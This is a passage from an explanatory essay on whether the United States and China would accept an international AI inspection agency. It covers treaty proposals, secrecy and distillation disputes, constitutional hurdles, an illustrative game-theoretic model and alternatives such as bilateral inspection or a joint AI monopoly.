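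Emery-Xu and colleagues do not predict that great powers will refuse. They think it is too soon to tell which form of international control is most feasible, and they add that intelligent technology is itself unprecedented. But they set a demanding standard for any treaty: inspectors would have to discover a breach before the cheating state gained a decisive lead, other states would need some way to stop it in that time, and nobody should end up worse off if the agreement collapsed. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American plan for controlling atomic energy, found "no prospect of security" in a system that relied on inspection. The report blamed national rivalry as much as technical difficulty.

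### Secrets in data centres and laboratories

Unlike a missile, a cyberweapon may become less effective once an inspector has counted it, because it often depends on a flaw that the target will repair on learning of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that "an enumerated digital arsenal is a compromised arsenal". Events in 2026 gave both Washington and Beijing further reasons to worry about what inspectors might learn.

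In recent months, two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were each testing unreleased models when their researchers discovered flaws in part of the cryptography on which internet security depends. The companies disclosed this in a joint statement on 5 December, saying that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). They had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to reveal and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

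VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause this work, though it was unclear whether all of them did. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had learned that the companies believed they could plausibly break some encryption with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. In their own statement, the companies do not mention a pause, and they argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

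Whatever the agency asked for, the findings were the kind of secrets a government would want to keep from foreign inspectors. If a Chinese inspector had been entitled to read test records at one of these companies in October, he could have learned that a widely used form of encryption was weak months or years before banks and ministries replaced it. He might also have learned which line of attack had worked. Even the amount of computing power the company assigned to the problem would have been a clue.

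Several proposals would have an agency test models for dangerous capabilities, and a good test should detect whether a model can break encryption. The more useful the tests were, the more valuable their results would be to an intelligence service. Inspectors who only measured a data centre's electricity use would learn much less.

The laboratories that an agency would visit also work increasingly closely with American intelligence. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The NSA is also pushing to adopt AI faster, according to Defense One (2026). Emery-Xu and colleagues thought inspection would be easier to negotiate while private firms led AI research and states stayed in the background. They doubted that this arrangement would last, and it has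 not lasted in the United States.

The dispute over distillation has damaged trust further. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It is legal and common, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. In September 2026 the US government accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation on an industrial scale. The accusation appeared in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

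According to the three agencies, the companies had drawn billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from American systems since at least late 2024. They had disguised their requests by routing them through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", and the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and advised American companies to detect suspicious customers and subtly alter the answers those customers receive.

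Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US Commerce Department officials raised it in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

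Some of the knowledge has reached the Chinese armed forces. Another Reuters review, of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

An American official who accepts these findings will ask how much more Chinese engineers could learn inside a data centre than they did as paying customers. Beijing has its own reasons to refuse. Training records could show whether a Chinese company had used outputs from American models, which would be evidence for sanctions. A chip inventory would show Washington where its export controls were working and how advanced China's own chips were. Each government could therefore expect the other to use inspection reports against it, even if every inspector was honest.

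The distillation dispute also weakens one part of the case for refusal. If followers can recover much of a leader's advantage by buying access to its models, then a lead in AI won't last as long as people who expect refusal assume, and the leader loses less by giving up some of it. Those people can reply that Washington is trying to block distillation to make its lead last longer.

### Officials whom voters cannot remove

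When Kratsios rejected global governance at the Security Council, he also invoked the representatives of the American people, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. This reflects an old idea in American politics. Voters can replace members of Congress who ban a useful technology or permit a dangerous one, but not the director of an international agency or the foreign governments on its board.

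The accountability objection would stand even if the agency were competent and leaked nothing. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that an agency with real control over AI development would need strong protection from politics, which might make it one of the least political international bodies created so far. Supporters want this independence so that no government can distort the agency's findings, but critics object that it would also leave nobody able to correct the agency's mistakes.

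The agency would also be political. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues that a single global AI organisation would struggle with UN members' rival strategic priorities and differing political values. The agency's founders would have to decide how many votes China had, and whether a model that criticised a government counted as a risk. International bodies also tend to reflect the balance of power when they are created, and to become more contested as that balance shifts.

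The objection is weak against inspectors who only report, since their information may even help elected officials make better decisions. It is much stronger against an agency that could order an American company to stop training. The Senate's approval of the treaty would do little to answer the objection if the agency kept making new rules for the next 20 years.

Supporters can answer that voters already have no control over AI. Nobody elects the heads of AI companies, and Americans cannot vote out a Chinese developer whose system harms them. This shows that national elections cannot make every dangerous developer accountable. But an international official would still not be accountable to voters, so people who object on principle have no reason to change their minds.

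China's leaders do not face elections, so this argument has no direct equivalent in Beijing. But they insist that other states stay out of China's domestic affairs, which can lead them to the same conclusion.

### The Senate and the Constitution

An American president can sign a treaty but needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify it. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. No party has held two-thirds of the Senate since the 1960s, so a treaty needs support from both parties, and the Senate has rejected arms-control treaties before. Possible opponents of an AI treaty include senators from states with large data centres, defenders of national sovereignty and anyone who thinks China would cheat.

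The president could avoid the two-thirds rule by concluding an executive agreement, or by asking both houses of Congress to approve the deal by simple majorities. An executive agreement is quicker, but the next president could easily drop it. Chinese negotiators would know this, so they would hesitate to open sensitive sites in return for access that might end after the next election. They might also refuse to make early concessions for a treaty that the Senate could reject.

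Even after ratification, Congress would probably have to pass a law obliging companies to admit the inspectors, since most American data centres are private property. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches, and courts do not let a treaty override it, so inspectors would generally need the owner's consent or a warrant. For the chemical weapons treaty, Congress provided for warrants when an owner refuses, and a similar law could cover routine visits to data centres. Challenge inspections would be harder, because a judge would have to approve a search at short notice on a foreign government's suspicion, and the evidence might be intelligence that the government did not want to show.

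Companies could also argue that forced disclosure of trade secrets takes their property and that the government owes them compensation, which might run to billions of dollars for the design of a leading model. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that software resembles speech, so regulating it could raise questions under the First Amendment. The United States already treats some ideas about building nuclear weapons as secret from birth, even when people work them out without classified sources, but whether that doctrine is constitutional remains unsettled. An order to stop training or publishing a model would be far more likely to prompt a First Amendment challenge than a visit to count chips would.

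These questions give opponents several chances to delay or weaken an inspection treaty after the president has agreed to it, though none of them makes a treaty impossible. The Chinese government has no comparable obstacles, because the Communist Party controls both the legislature and the courts.

### A simple model of the choice

A small model shows how the arguments about power and secrecy fit together. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Two states can race to build the most powerful AI or restrain themselves under an agreement with inspectors. The model uses these quantities:

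- *W* is what a state gains by winning the race, and also what it loses by losing.
- *p* is its chance of winning.
- *d* is the chance that racing ends in a disaster for both states.
- *D* is what the disaster costs each of them.
- *s* is the cost of the secrets that inspectors expose.
- *q* is the chance that they catch a cheat.

Mutual restraint is worth 0 before the cost of exposed secrets, so joining is worth −*s*. Racing brings *W* with probability *p* and −*W* with probability 1−*p*, minus the expected cost of disaster. That comes to (2*p*−1)*W* − *dD*. A state prefers to join when −*s* is greater than this, or:

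*s* + (2*p*−1)*W* < *dD*

A state that has joined can still cheat. Suppose the two are equal rivals. If inspectors miss the cheating, the cheat wins the race and gains *W*. If they catch it, the agreement ends and the two race as equals, so that on average neither gains. Cheating carries the risk of disaster in both cases, and the secrets are already exposed. Staying honest is therefore better when:

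(1−*q*)*W* < *dD*

Let *W* be 10, *D* 100 and *s* 2. The table shows how likely a disaster must be before each choice makes sense.

| Choice | Condition | Chance of disaster needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals join (*p* = 0.5) | 2 < 100*d* | Above 2% |
| A leader joins (*p* = 0.7) | 6 < 100*d* | Above 6% |
| A follower joins (*p* = 0.3) | −2 < 100*d* | Any, even zero |
| Equal rivals stay honest, no detection (*q* = 0) | 10 < 100*d* | Above 10% |
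| Equal rivals stay honest, good detection (*q* = 0.8) | 2 < 100*d* | Above 2% |

Suppose two governments racing to build advanced AI both put the chance of disaster at 5%. If they were evenly matched, both would want an agreement, but without detection each would gain by secretly breaking it. Each could work this out about the other, so neither would have reason to trust the agreement. To change that, inspectors would need a better than even chance of catching a cheat. If one state had a 70% chance of winning the race, it would not join, however good the inspectors were.

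A larger prize makes the leader more reluctant to join. If *W* were 50, a leader would join only above 22%, while equal rivals would still join above 2%, because each is as likely to lose as to win. Overconfidence also makes governments more reluctant. If both believed they had a 70% chance of winning, at least one would be wrong, but both would behave like leaders and stay out below 6%. More damaging secrets raise every threshold for joining. With *s* at 8, equals would join above 8% and a leader above 12%.

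People who expect refusal in effect assume that *W* and *s* are large, that *q* is small, and that governments consider *d* small. Later sections cover the evidence on detection, secrets and fear of disaster. Fear of disaster matters a great deal. Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. A government that still thought so would put *d* close to zero and would not join, whether it was level with its rivals or ahead of them.

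The results also depend on how bad the disaster is. In the example, it is ten times as bad as losing the race. If a government thought losing would be as bad as the disaster, *D* would be 10, and the thresholds for joining would rise to 20% for equals and 60% for a leader. Some officials in both capitals may well see losing that way.

Other assumptions make agreement look easier than it would be. In the model, restraint removes the danger completely, a state gives up no medical or economic benefits by slowing down, inspectors never accuse an honest state, and a state that discovers the other is cheating still has time to catch up. There is also no third country that might race while the two hold back.

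The model leaves out several things that could make agreement easier. Its states choose only once, so they cannot build trust through small steps, and they cannot pay each other, share the benefits of AI or punish a cheat except by racing. Other simplifications may make agreement look easier than it is. The model assumes that a secret race by one state is as dangerous as an open race between two, but a single racer might have more time to be careful, which would make cheating more attractive. It also treats each state as one person weighing risks and benefits, which leaves out the Senate, the companies and the voters who would reject foreign inspectors whatever the odds.

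## The view that great powers would accept an agency on the right terms

People who think great powers could accept an agency agree that neither Washington nor Beijing will restrain its AI development on trust alone, and they think this is why both might want inspectors. A government worried about what its own companies are building can let them continue, slow them down alone, or slow them down on condition that its rival verifiably does the same. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A government that already wants some restraint loses less by admitting inspectors than by giving up its position without getting any restraint from its rival.

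In a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that each could post inspectors outside designated plants of the other for thirteen years. The inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, and X-ray some of them, but they could not enter the plant. Each government learned whether missiles were leaving but little about how the other built them. How much sovereignty a state gives up therefore depends on how the inspection is designed. A state might let an AI agency measure electricity at a data centre's fence but refuse to let it read the code on an engineer's screen.

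This argument applies only to governments that want restraint. The Cold War superpowers could both do without their medium-range missiles, but Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China feared AI enough to agree to a halt. Governments would not need to fear AI as much to accept an agency that checked safety without halting development.

### Three proposals

Researchers have proposed very different designs for such an agency. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agency that grows slowly out of national regulation. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that pauses a project only if testers find it too dangerous. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, would stop all development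 of more capable general AI, possibly for decades.

All three decide which projects count by the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it exists, but a company can estimate its training FLOP in advance, and large numbers of the chips involved are hard to hide.

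| | Belfield | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | About 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | National safety institutes set and revise it | Approval above 10²² FLOP, ban above 10²⁴ |
| What inspectors check | Published documents, then chips by remote means, then the largest data centres | Models, security, company procedures, chip sales and sites | All clusters above a small size, chip factories and some research |
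| Who decides | National regulators approve training; chip-exporting members decide who may buy | Safety institutes judge the risk; governments enforce a pause | The United States and China, each with a veto |
| What a state gets | Advanced chips and a share in research | Shared benefits and trade | Chips, continued use of existing AI and evidence of its rival's restraint |

Suppose an American company plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It has chips equivalent to 50,000 Nvidia H100s, which researchers use as a yardstick. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the run would take about ten weeks.

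### An agency that starts with national regulators

Under Belfield's plan, the company would notify its own government and submit a risk assessment. In time, it might also need approval before starting. An International AI Agency would align these national rules and check that countries applied them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote the technology it monitored.

Belfield describes five phases. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models, first run their own tests. They then share data and staff and agree on the best methods, which governments adopt as common safeguards at international AI summits. Monitoring begins in the fourth phase, when the agency compares what companies publish with what they promised. It later tries out cryptographic checks that show whether chips are being used for an undeclared run without revealing what they compute. Inspectors visit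 only the largest data centres, and only in the last phase. They might only check a few randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring devices.

Under this plan, no international official could stop the American company's run. Inspectors visiting the company would want to look at hardware and would not need to see the model.

Belfield expects such powers to grow because the IAEA's did. Its first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Governments agreed on its model inspection agreement in the early 1970s, about thirteen years after the agency was founded.

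To give states a reason to join, Belfield adds a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule against exporting nuclear material to states that do not accept safeguards. Members would give each advanced AI chip a unique identity and record its movements in a registry, which auditors would use to trace who had held it. The registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Manufacturers would later add security features, such as a way to confirm a chip's location. Members would also refuse to sell large quantities of these chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. This would affect few buyers, since fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip. He thinks the threat of losing access would last because companies need each new generation of chips to stay at the frontier, so a state could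 not rely on a stockpile.

The plan is weakest where it most needs the consent of great powers. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to American export controls and fears of Chinese espionage. He argues that his chip agreement would still be better for China than the export controls of the time, because China could regain access by accepting safeguards. But China would have to accept rules written by its rivals. Belfield also relied on American support for the AI summits, but the Trump administration has since turned against global governance of AI.

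### A treaty that pauses only dangerous projects

Scholefield and colleagues' Conditional AI Safety Treaty would cover private and public projects, ideally including military ones. They say it would need both the United States and China to be effective. They leave the compute threshold to the safety institutes because earlier proposals ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The American company's run would exceed all of these thresholds.

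Testers from a safety institute or another public body would examine the company's model at agreed intervals during training, with access to at least some of its inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check the company's security and its procedures for managing risk. Cloud providers would report how much computation their customers used. If the institutes decided that the model posed an unacceptable risk, the US government would have to make the company pause. Authorities would verify all this mainly by tracking chips and energy use, but also through routine or challenge inspections. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out the inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

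The condition is a clever way to win consent because governments can sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A government that doubts the danger can sign because it expects the pause never to happen, and one that fears the danger can sign because it expects protection.

Their disagreement would return as soon as a test gave a worrying result. Scholefield and colleagues report that changing a test's prompts can significantly change its outcome, and that Britain's institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Failing a test of dangerous knowledge is good evidence that a model is harmless in that respect, but a model that passes by answering hard biology questions may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. A government with billions of dollars at stake would therefore have plenty of grounds to contest an order to pause.

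National institutes may be able to do the most sensitive testing only on models from their own country, so they would have to recognise each other's results. Beijing would then rely on an American institute to test American models, and Washington on a Chinese institute to test Chinese ones. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The proposal does not specify whose judgement would prevail if one country's institute cleared a model and another's did not.

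### A treaty that halts the race

Scher and colleagues want no one to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to do so safely. Under their draft, the American company could not carry out its run at all, because its chips would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in less than six hours.

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) and place it in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. The state would register the chips' type, number, location and, where possible, serial numbers, update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would have continuous access to the facilities and would monitor chip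 factories so that no new chips went missing.

Smaller training runs, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. The inspectors would check that the training code used only approved methods. Anyone could train freely below 10²² FLOP, which takes 16 H100s about a week.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers build equally capable AI with less computation. Inspectors could interview scientists and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary here.

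They acknowledge that the agreement would also forgo useful AI capabilities, give authoritarian governments tools they could abuse, risk leaking sensitive information, and hurt industry and financial markets. It would also cede the American lead in AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had already trained a model with three times the permitted computation by 2025, so the cap would leave American companies no room to use their larger supply of chips, though they could keep running the models they already had.

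Scher and colleagues accept these costs because they think a race would be worse. They write that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, and argue that this risk alone should be enough to persuade governments to act. In the illustrative model from the previous section, a 10% risk of disaster would persuade a state with a 70% chance of winning the race to join, but not if the prize were five times as large. The argument therefore depends on both how much a leading state thinks it would gain by winning and how much it fears AI.

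### Why concessions can backfire

Negotiators can make any of these plans easier to accept by asking for less, but a weaker agency may also catch fewer cheats. In the same model, equal rivals with good detection join and stay honest if they put the risk of disaster above 2%. Suppose they agree to inspect far fewer sites, so that the harm from exposed secrets, *s*, falls from 2 to 1 and the chance of catching a cheat, *q*, falls from 0.8 to 0.4. They would then join if they put the risk above 1%, but stay honest only if they put it above 6%. A careful government might refuse an offer of lighter inspections because its rival would get them too.

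### Inspecting only the largest clusters

Belfield would limit visits to the largest clusters, which only a handful of companies own. This would spare universities and small firms from inspection and keep most of a country's computing out of foreigners' sight. The largest clusters are also easier for inspectors and intelligence agencies to find. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to detect, and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100.

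The protection weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years. Inspectors might miss a cluster that small, though one with 100,000 chips is easy to find.

An agency could respond by lowering its threshold, but it would then have to inspect more and more sites, including those whose owners had supported the treaty because it exempted them. The alternative is to slow the improvement of methods, which the MIRI draft tries to do by restricting research. Many governments would find such restrictions harder to accept than visits to data centres. A narrow scope is therefore a good opening offer, provided the treaty specifies how the threshold will change.

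### Lighter rules for military sites

Armed forces and intelligence agencies will probably resist inspection most. The MIRI draft keeps their data centres inside the treaty but allows for more automatic monitoring and less physical access by foreigners. A general who would turn away a Chinese or American engineer might accept a sealed meter on a power line.

Exempting military bases completely would win over more generals, but it would also give a government a place to hide a forbidden project. A chip registry might show that 60,000 chips had gone to an exempt base, but inspectors could not tell whether the chips were simulating weather or training a frontier model. If negotiators had to exempt some bases, they could cap the number of chips at each and have inspectors check deliveries and power use from outside, much as missile inspectors once watched factory gates. The cap would limit how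 much computing each base could do, although inspectors still would not know what the chips were being used for.

Scher and colleagues warn that different rules for different sites could also make the agreement less viable if states saw the rules as unfair. Countries without large armed forces would be opening nearly everything to inspectors, while the two strongest states kept their most worrying sites partly closed.

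### Seats and votes

The MIRI draft gives the United States and China extensive control over the agency. Its Executive Council starts with only these two members. Both must agree to any decision they initiate, and either can veto the technical staff's decisions. Neither would have to fear being outvoted, which answers much of the American objection to foreign officials giving orders.

The veto would also let the United States or China block a challenge inspection of its own territory. If American intelligence found signs of a secret data centre in Gansu, the council could send inspectors only with China's vote. Inspectors could still watch declared sites without a vote, and both countries would use their own satellites and spies. But a country that cheated would do so at undeclared sites, where it could veto an inspection.

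*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an alternative version from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of 15, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by other states. A simple majority could approve a challenge inspection, so China or the United States could lose the vote and have 24 hours to open the site. Because neither could veto an inspection, this version protects everyone better but would be much harder to get through the US Senate or past China's leaders.

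Both versions would make inspections easier to accept by limiting each state to 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council changed the limit, and by letting it reject individual inspectors. The chemical weapons treaty offers another compromise, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's council votes to stop it. On a council of two, a similar rule would let either rival inspect the other whenever it asked, up to the yearly limit. Governments that worry more about a rival cheating than about it prying into their own work might prefer that rule to a veto.

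The two drafts also handle secrets differently. Scher and colleagues would pass everything the technical staff learned to both Washington and Beijing, so that each could reach its own conclusions. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would have the agency keep details of declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. Sharing everything reassures a suspicious rival, but it also gives that rival the secrets the host most wants to protect. That might be tolerable under a complete halt, when nobody could lawfully use a frontier training secret, but it would give a competitor an advantage under Belfield's plan, where the race continues.

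All other countries would lose influence under the two-member council. The United States and China could amend the treaty for everyone, while the other parties could only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join anyway because of the two powers' influence, the benefits of membership and, if necessary, sanctions. That may be true of small states, but Russia and essential suppliers to the chip industry, such as the Netherlands and Japan, could reasonably ask for a seat.

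### Sharing chips and other benefits

Benefits can attract states that would gain little from inspection alone. Scholefield and colleagues consider shared benefits and trade the most promising incentives. They cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

Finding something to offer the leading countries is harder. China might value legal access to the best chips, although Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, and Chinese companies make their own chips. The United States already has the chips. It could gain customers abroad, but its main benefit would be evidence that China was keeping its promises.

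Adding a benefit, *b*, to the model shows what such offers can achieve. A state now joins when:

*s* + (2*p*−1)*W* < *dD* + *b*

Here *p* is its chance of winning the race, *W* the prize, *d* the chance of disaster and *D* the damage. With the earlier numbers, a benefit worth 3 would lower the risk at which a leader joins from 6% to 3%. If a cheat loses the benefit when inspectors catch it, equal rivals stay honest when:

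(1−*q*)*W* < *dD* + *qb*

The benefit encourages compliance only in proportion to *q*, the probability that inspectors catch a violator. If that probability is zero, even a generous benefit gives states no reason to comply.

Some benefits also make a later breach more dangerous, because a state could join, import chips for several years and then leave. Scher and colleagues reduce this risk by restricting chip-making equipment more tightly than chips. Members could normally buy chips, which last only a few years, but the United States and China would both have to approve each sale of chip-making equipment, which can supply a country for much longer. This equipment is probably the benefit that China would most want and the United States would be least willing to provide.

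### Starting with small steps

Negotiators could also phase in the demands on states, leaving inspection visits until last. Scholefield and colleagues would begin with incident reports, because people may respond only to evidence of actual harm, and reports of accidents could build support for a treaty. British and American safety institutes have already jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the two countries are allies. Scher and colleagues suggest that Washington and Beijing could later exchange confidential yearly declarations and announce large training runs in advance.

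| Step | What each side reveals | What the other still cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Failures it decides to report | Failures it keeps quiet |
| Joint tests | How a particular model behaves | Models it does not submit |
| Declarations | The purpose and abilities of major systems, and the location and capacity of data centres | Sites it leaves off the list |
| Visits | What is inside declared sites | Undeclared sites, without challenge inspections |

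Each step lets officials find out whether the other side keeps its word before they risk anything more valuable. The two governments took their first steps in 2026, agreeing on an incident channel in September and issuing a statement on military AI in November. Both resemble measures in the first two of the six stages that Scher and colleagues describe. The governments were willing to accept these measures, but neither measure includes any verification, so they provide almost no protection so far.

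Critics object that the early steps may never lead to the later ones. Incident reports cause a government some embarrassment, while visits may expose its secrets, so success with reports is weak evidence that it would admit inspectors. Leaders could also cite the reports as proof that they had dealt with the problem. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft also advises against smaller steps, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

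Delay could also mean that states have to accept more intrusive inspections. Scher and colleagues point out that before anyone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors need only watch for new training. Afterwards they must also watch what existing models are doing, which is far more intrusive. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies, so watching only for new training may already be too little. If AI inspectors took as long to gain access as the IAEA's did, they could arrive more than a decade too late.

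Supporters of small steps reply that no government is offering a large one. Scher and colleagues would prefer a full halt but set out a staged route because the political will for a halt does not exist. Early steps also produce what a later treaty would need, such as tested instruments and officials who know their counterparts. If an accident suddenly made leaders willing to accept inspectors, those preparations could save months or years.

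This is a good reason to begin with small steps, but governments might then stop. A treaty could make stopping harder. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas for a framework convention, a broad treaty that states fill in later with detailed protocols, as they did on climate change. Villalobos and Maas would list the planned protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating them, and set up the institution and its means of verification straight away. Washington and Beijing could, for example, agree to incident reports now and set dates for negotiating declarations and visits. Either could still miss those dates, but the other would then know it was stalling and could withhold chips or information until talks resumed.

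## The view that another arrangement will take its place

A government could want protection from dangerous AI and still see no need for a global inspection agency. Some people expect a substitute because they think the great powers will refuse an agency, while others would prefer a substitute even if an agency were possible. The main alternatives are direct inspection between the United States and China, a joint project that would be the only one building the most advanced AI, mutual threats of sabotage, and national rules that governments align.

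### Direct inspection between the United States and China

The United States and China could inspect each other without an agency. Each would send officials to the other's declared data centres to count chips and attach meters, much as the Cold War superpowers inspected each other's missiles. Only two governments would have to agree, and neither would have to accept the votes of other countries. Each would also see for itself whether its main rival was racing to build advanced AI.

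Even people who want an agency expect the United States and China to check compliance for themselves. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, both countries promise not to interfere with each other's satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing, in language borrowed from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It also provides protection and asylum for whistleblowers.

Inspections could start before better instruments exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible but that physical inspections could often stand in for them. But inspectors see more than instruments would reveal, and in a two-country deal they work for the rival. A Chinese government inspector who learned a training secret in Texas would be doing his job by passing it to Beijing, while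 an international inspector who did the same would be breaking the agency's rules.

Disputes would also have no neutral judge. Suppose American inspectors found a locked hall drawing 40 megawatts in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and their hosts said it ran a payment system. Washington might call this a violation, Beijing might call the accusation a pretext, and no third party would have seen the hall. A joint commission could discuss the dispute, but with equal numbers from each side it could easily deadlock.

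A two-country deal would also leave a gap in third countries. If a Chinese company rented 50,000 chips in Malaysia, American inspectors could not enter the building unless Malaysia had also agreed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests searching the records of companies that supply data centres for signs of hidden clusters, but some of those companies would also be outside the deal.

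The existing US–China talks are a long way from this. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel for AI incidents or what would follow an alert. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, expected no treaty from the talks but wanted the two sides to start discussing how to slow development, which would give inspectors something to check.

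### One joint project

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an "International Monopoly", in which only a single international body builds the most advanced AI. They take the idea from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, which rejected inspection and proposed instead that an international body control all uranium and thorium, including the mines. An AI monopoly would control the supply of advanced chips and might keep its training methods secret. Countries and companies could still write code and analyse data, but they could not build the most powerful systems without the joint project.

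Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, describe such a project in more detail. Scientists from all member countries would work in closed facilities on an isolated network. Everyone else's training runs would have to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues also chose, and a regulator would oversee runs somewhat below it. The project would keep a "kill switch" for halting training or withdrawing a model in an emergency, and officials would hold drills to time this.

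Emery-Xu and colleagues think a monopoly needs less intrusive monitoring because inspectors would have less to find out. Under a treaty that lets companies keep large clusters, an inspector who visits 30,000 chips must learn what they are computing. If only the joint project may own that many chips, the inspector only has to check whether the cluster exists and doesn't need to read any code.

The project's head start could also discourage others from competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that if the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, even other great powers might have no hope of catching up. A joint project of this kind would need little monitoring and no Chinese consent, but Beijing would probably treat it as a hostile alliance.

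A monopoly would take more sovereignty from states than inspection would, because they would lose the technology itself. A country that admits inspectors keeps its data centres, its models and the option of leaving. A member of the monopoly would depend on an international body for systems its hospitals and armed forces wanted, and would have little to fall back on if that body failed. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that the organisation might seize power, or that a group of states might capture it and shut the others out. They expect countries of the Global South to distrust it for that reason. The monopoly's supporters hope that a scientific body without armed forces could not dominate anyone, just as an agency with nuclear material but no missiles could not deliver a warhead. The comparison is weak because an AI system can itself attack computers over a network.

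As a safeguard, each great power could hold a cryptographic key, so that no training run could start until all of them had consented. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the United States and China are more likely to give each other a key to a third party's computers than to their own. They also propose building the project where any major power could stop it with a conventional strike. But keys would let one government block useful safety research, and bombing the site would achieve little if someone had already copied the model.

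Better training methods would also erode the monopoly, because forbidden systems would need fewer chips. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that if even modest AI could help someone build a biological weapon, the monopoly would need global verification as well. Somebody would also have to persuade American and Chinese companies to surrender the large clusters they already own. Emery-Xu and colleagues think governments would consider all this only if they had an acute shared interest in ending the competition, unless a monopoly emerged on its own from economies of scale.

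### Deterrence by sabotage

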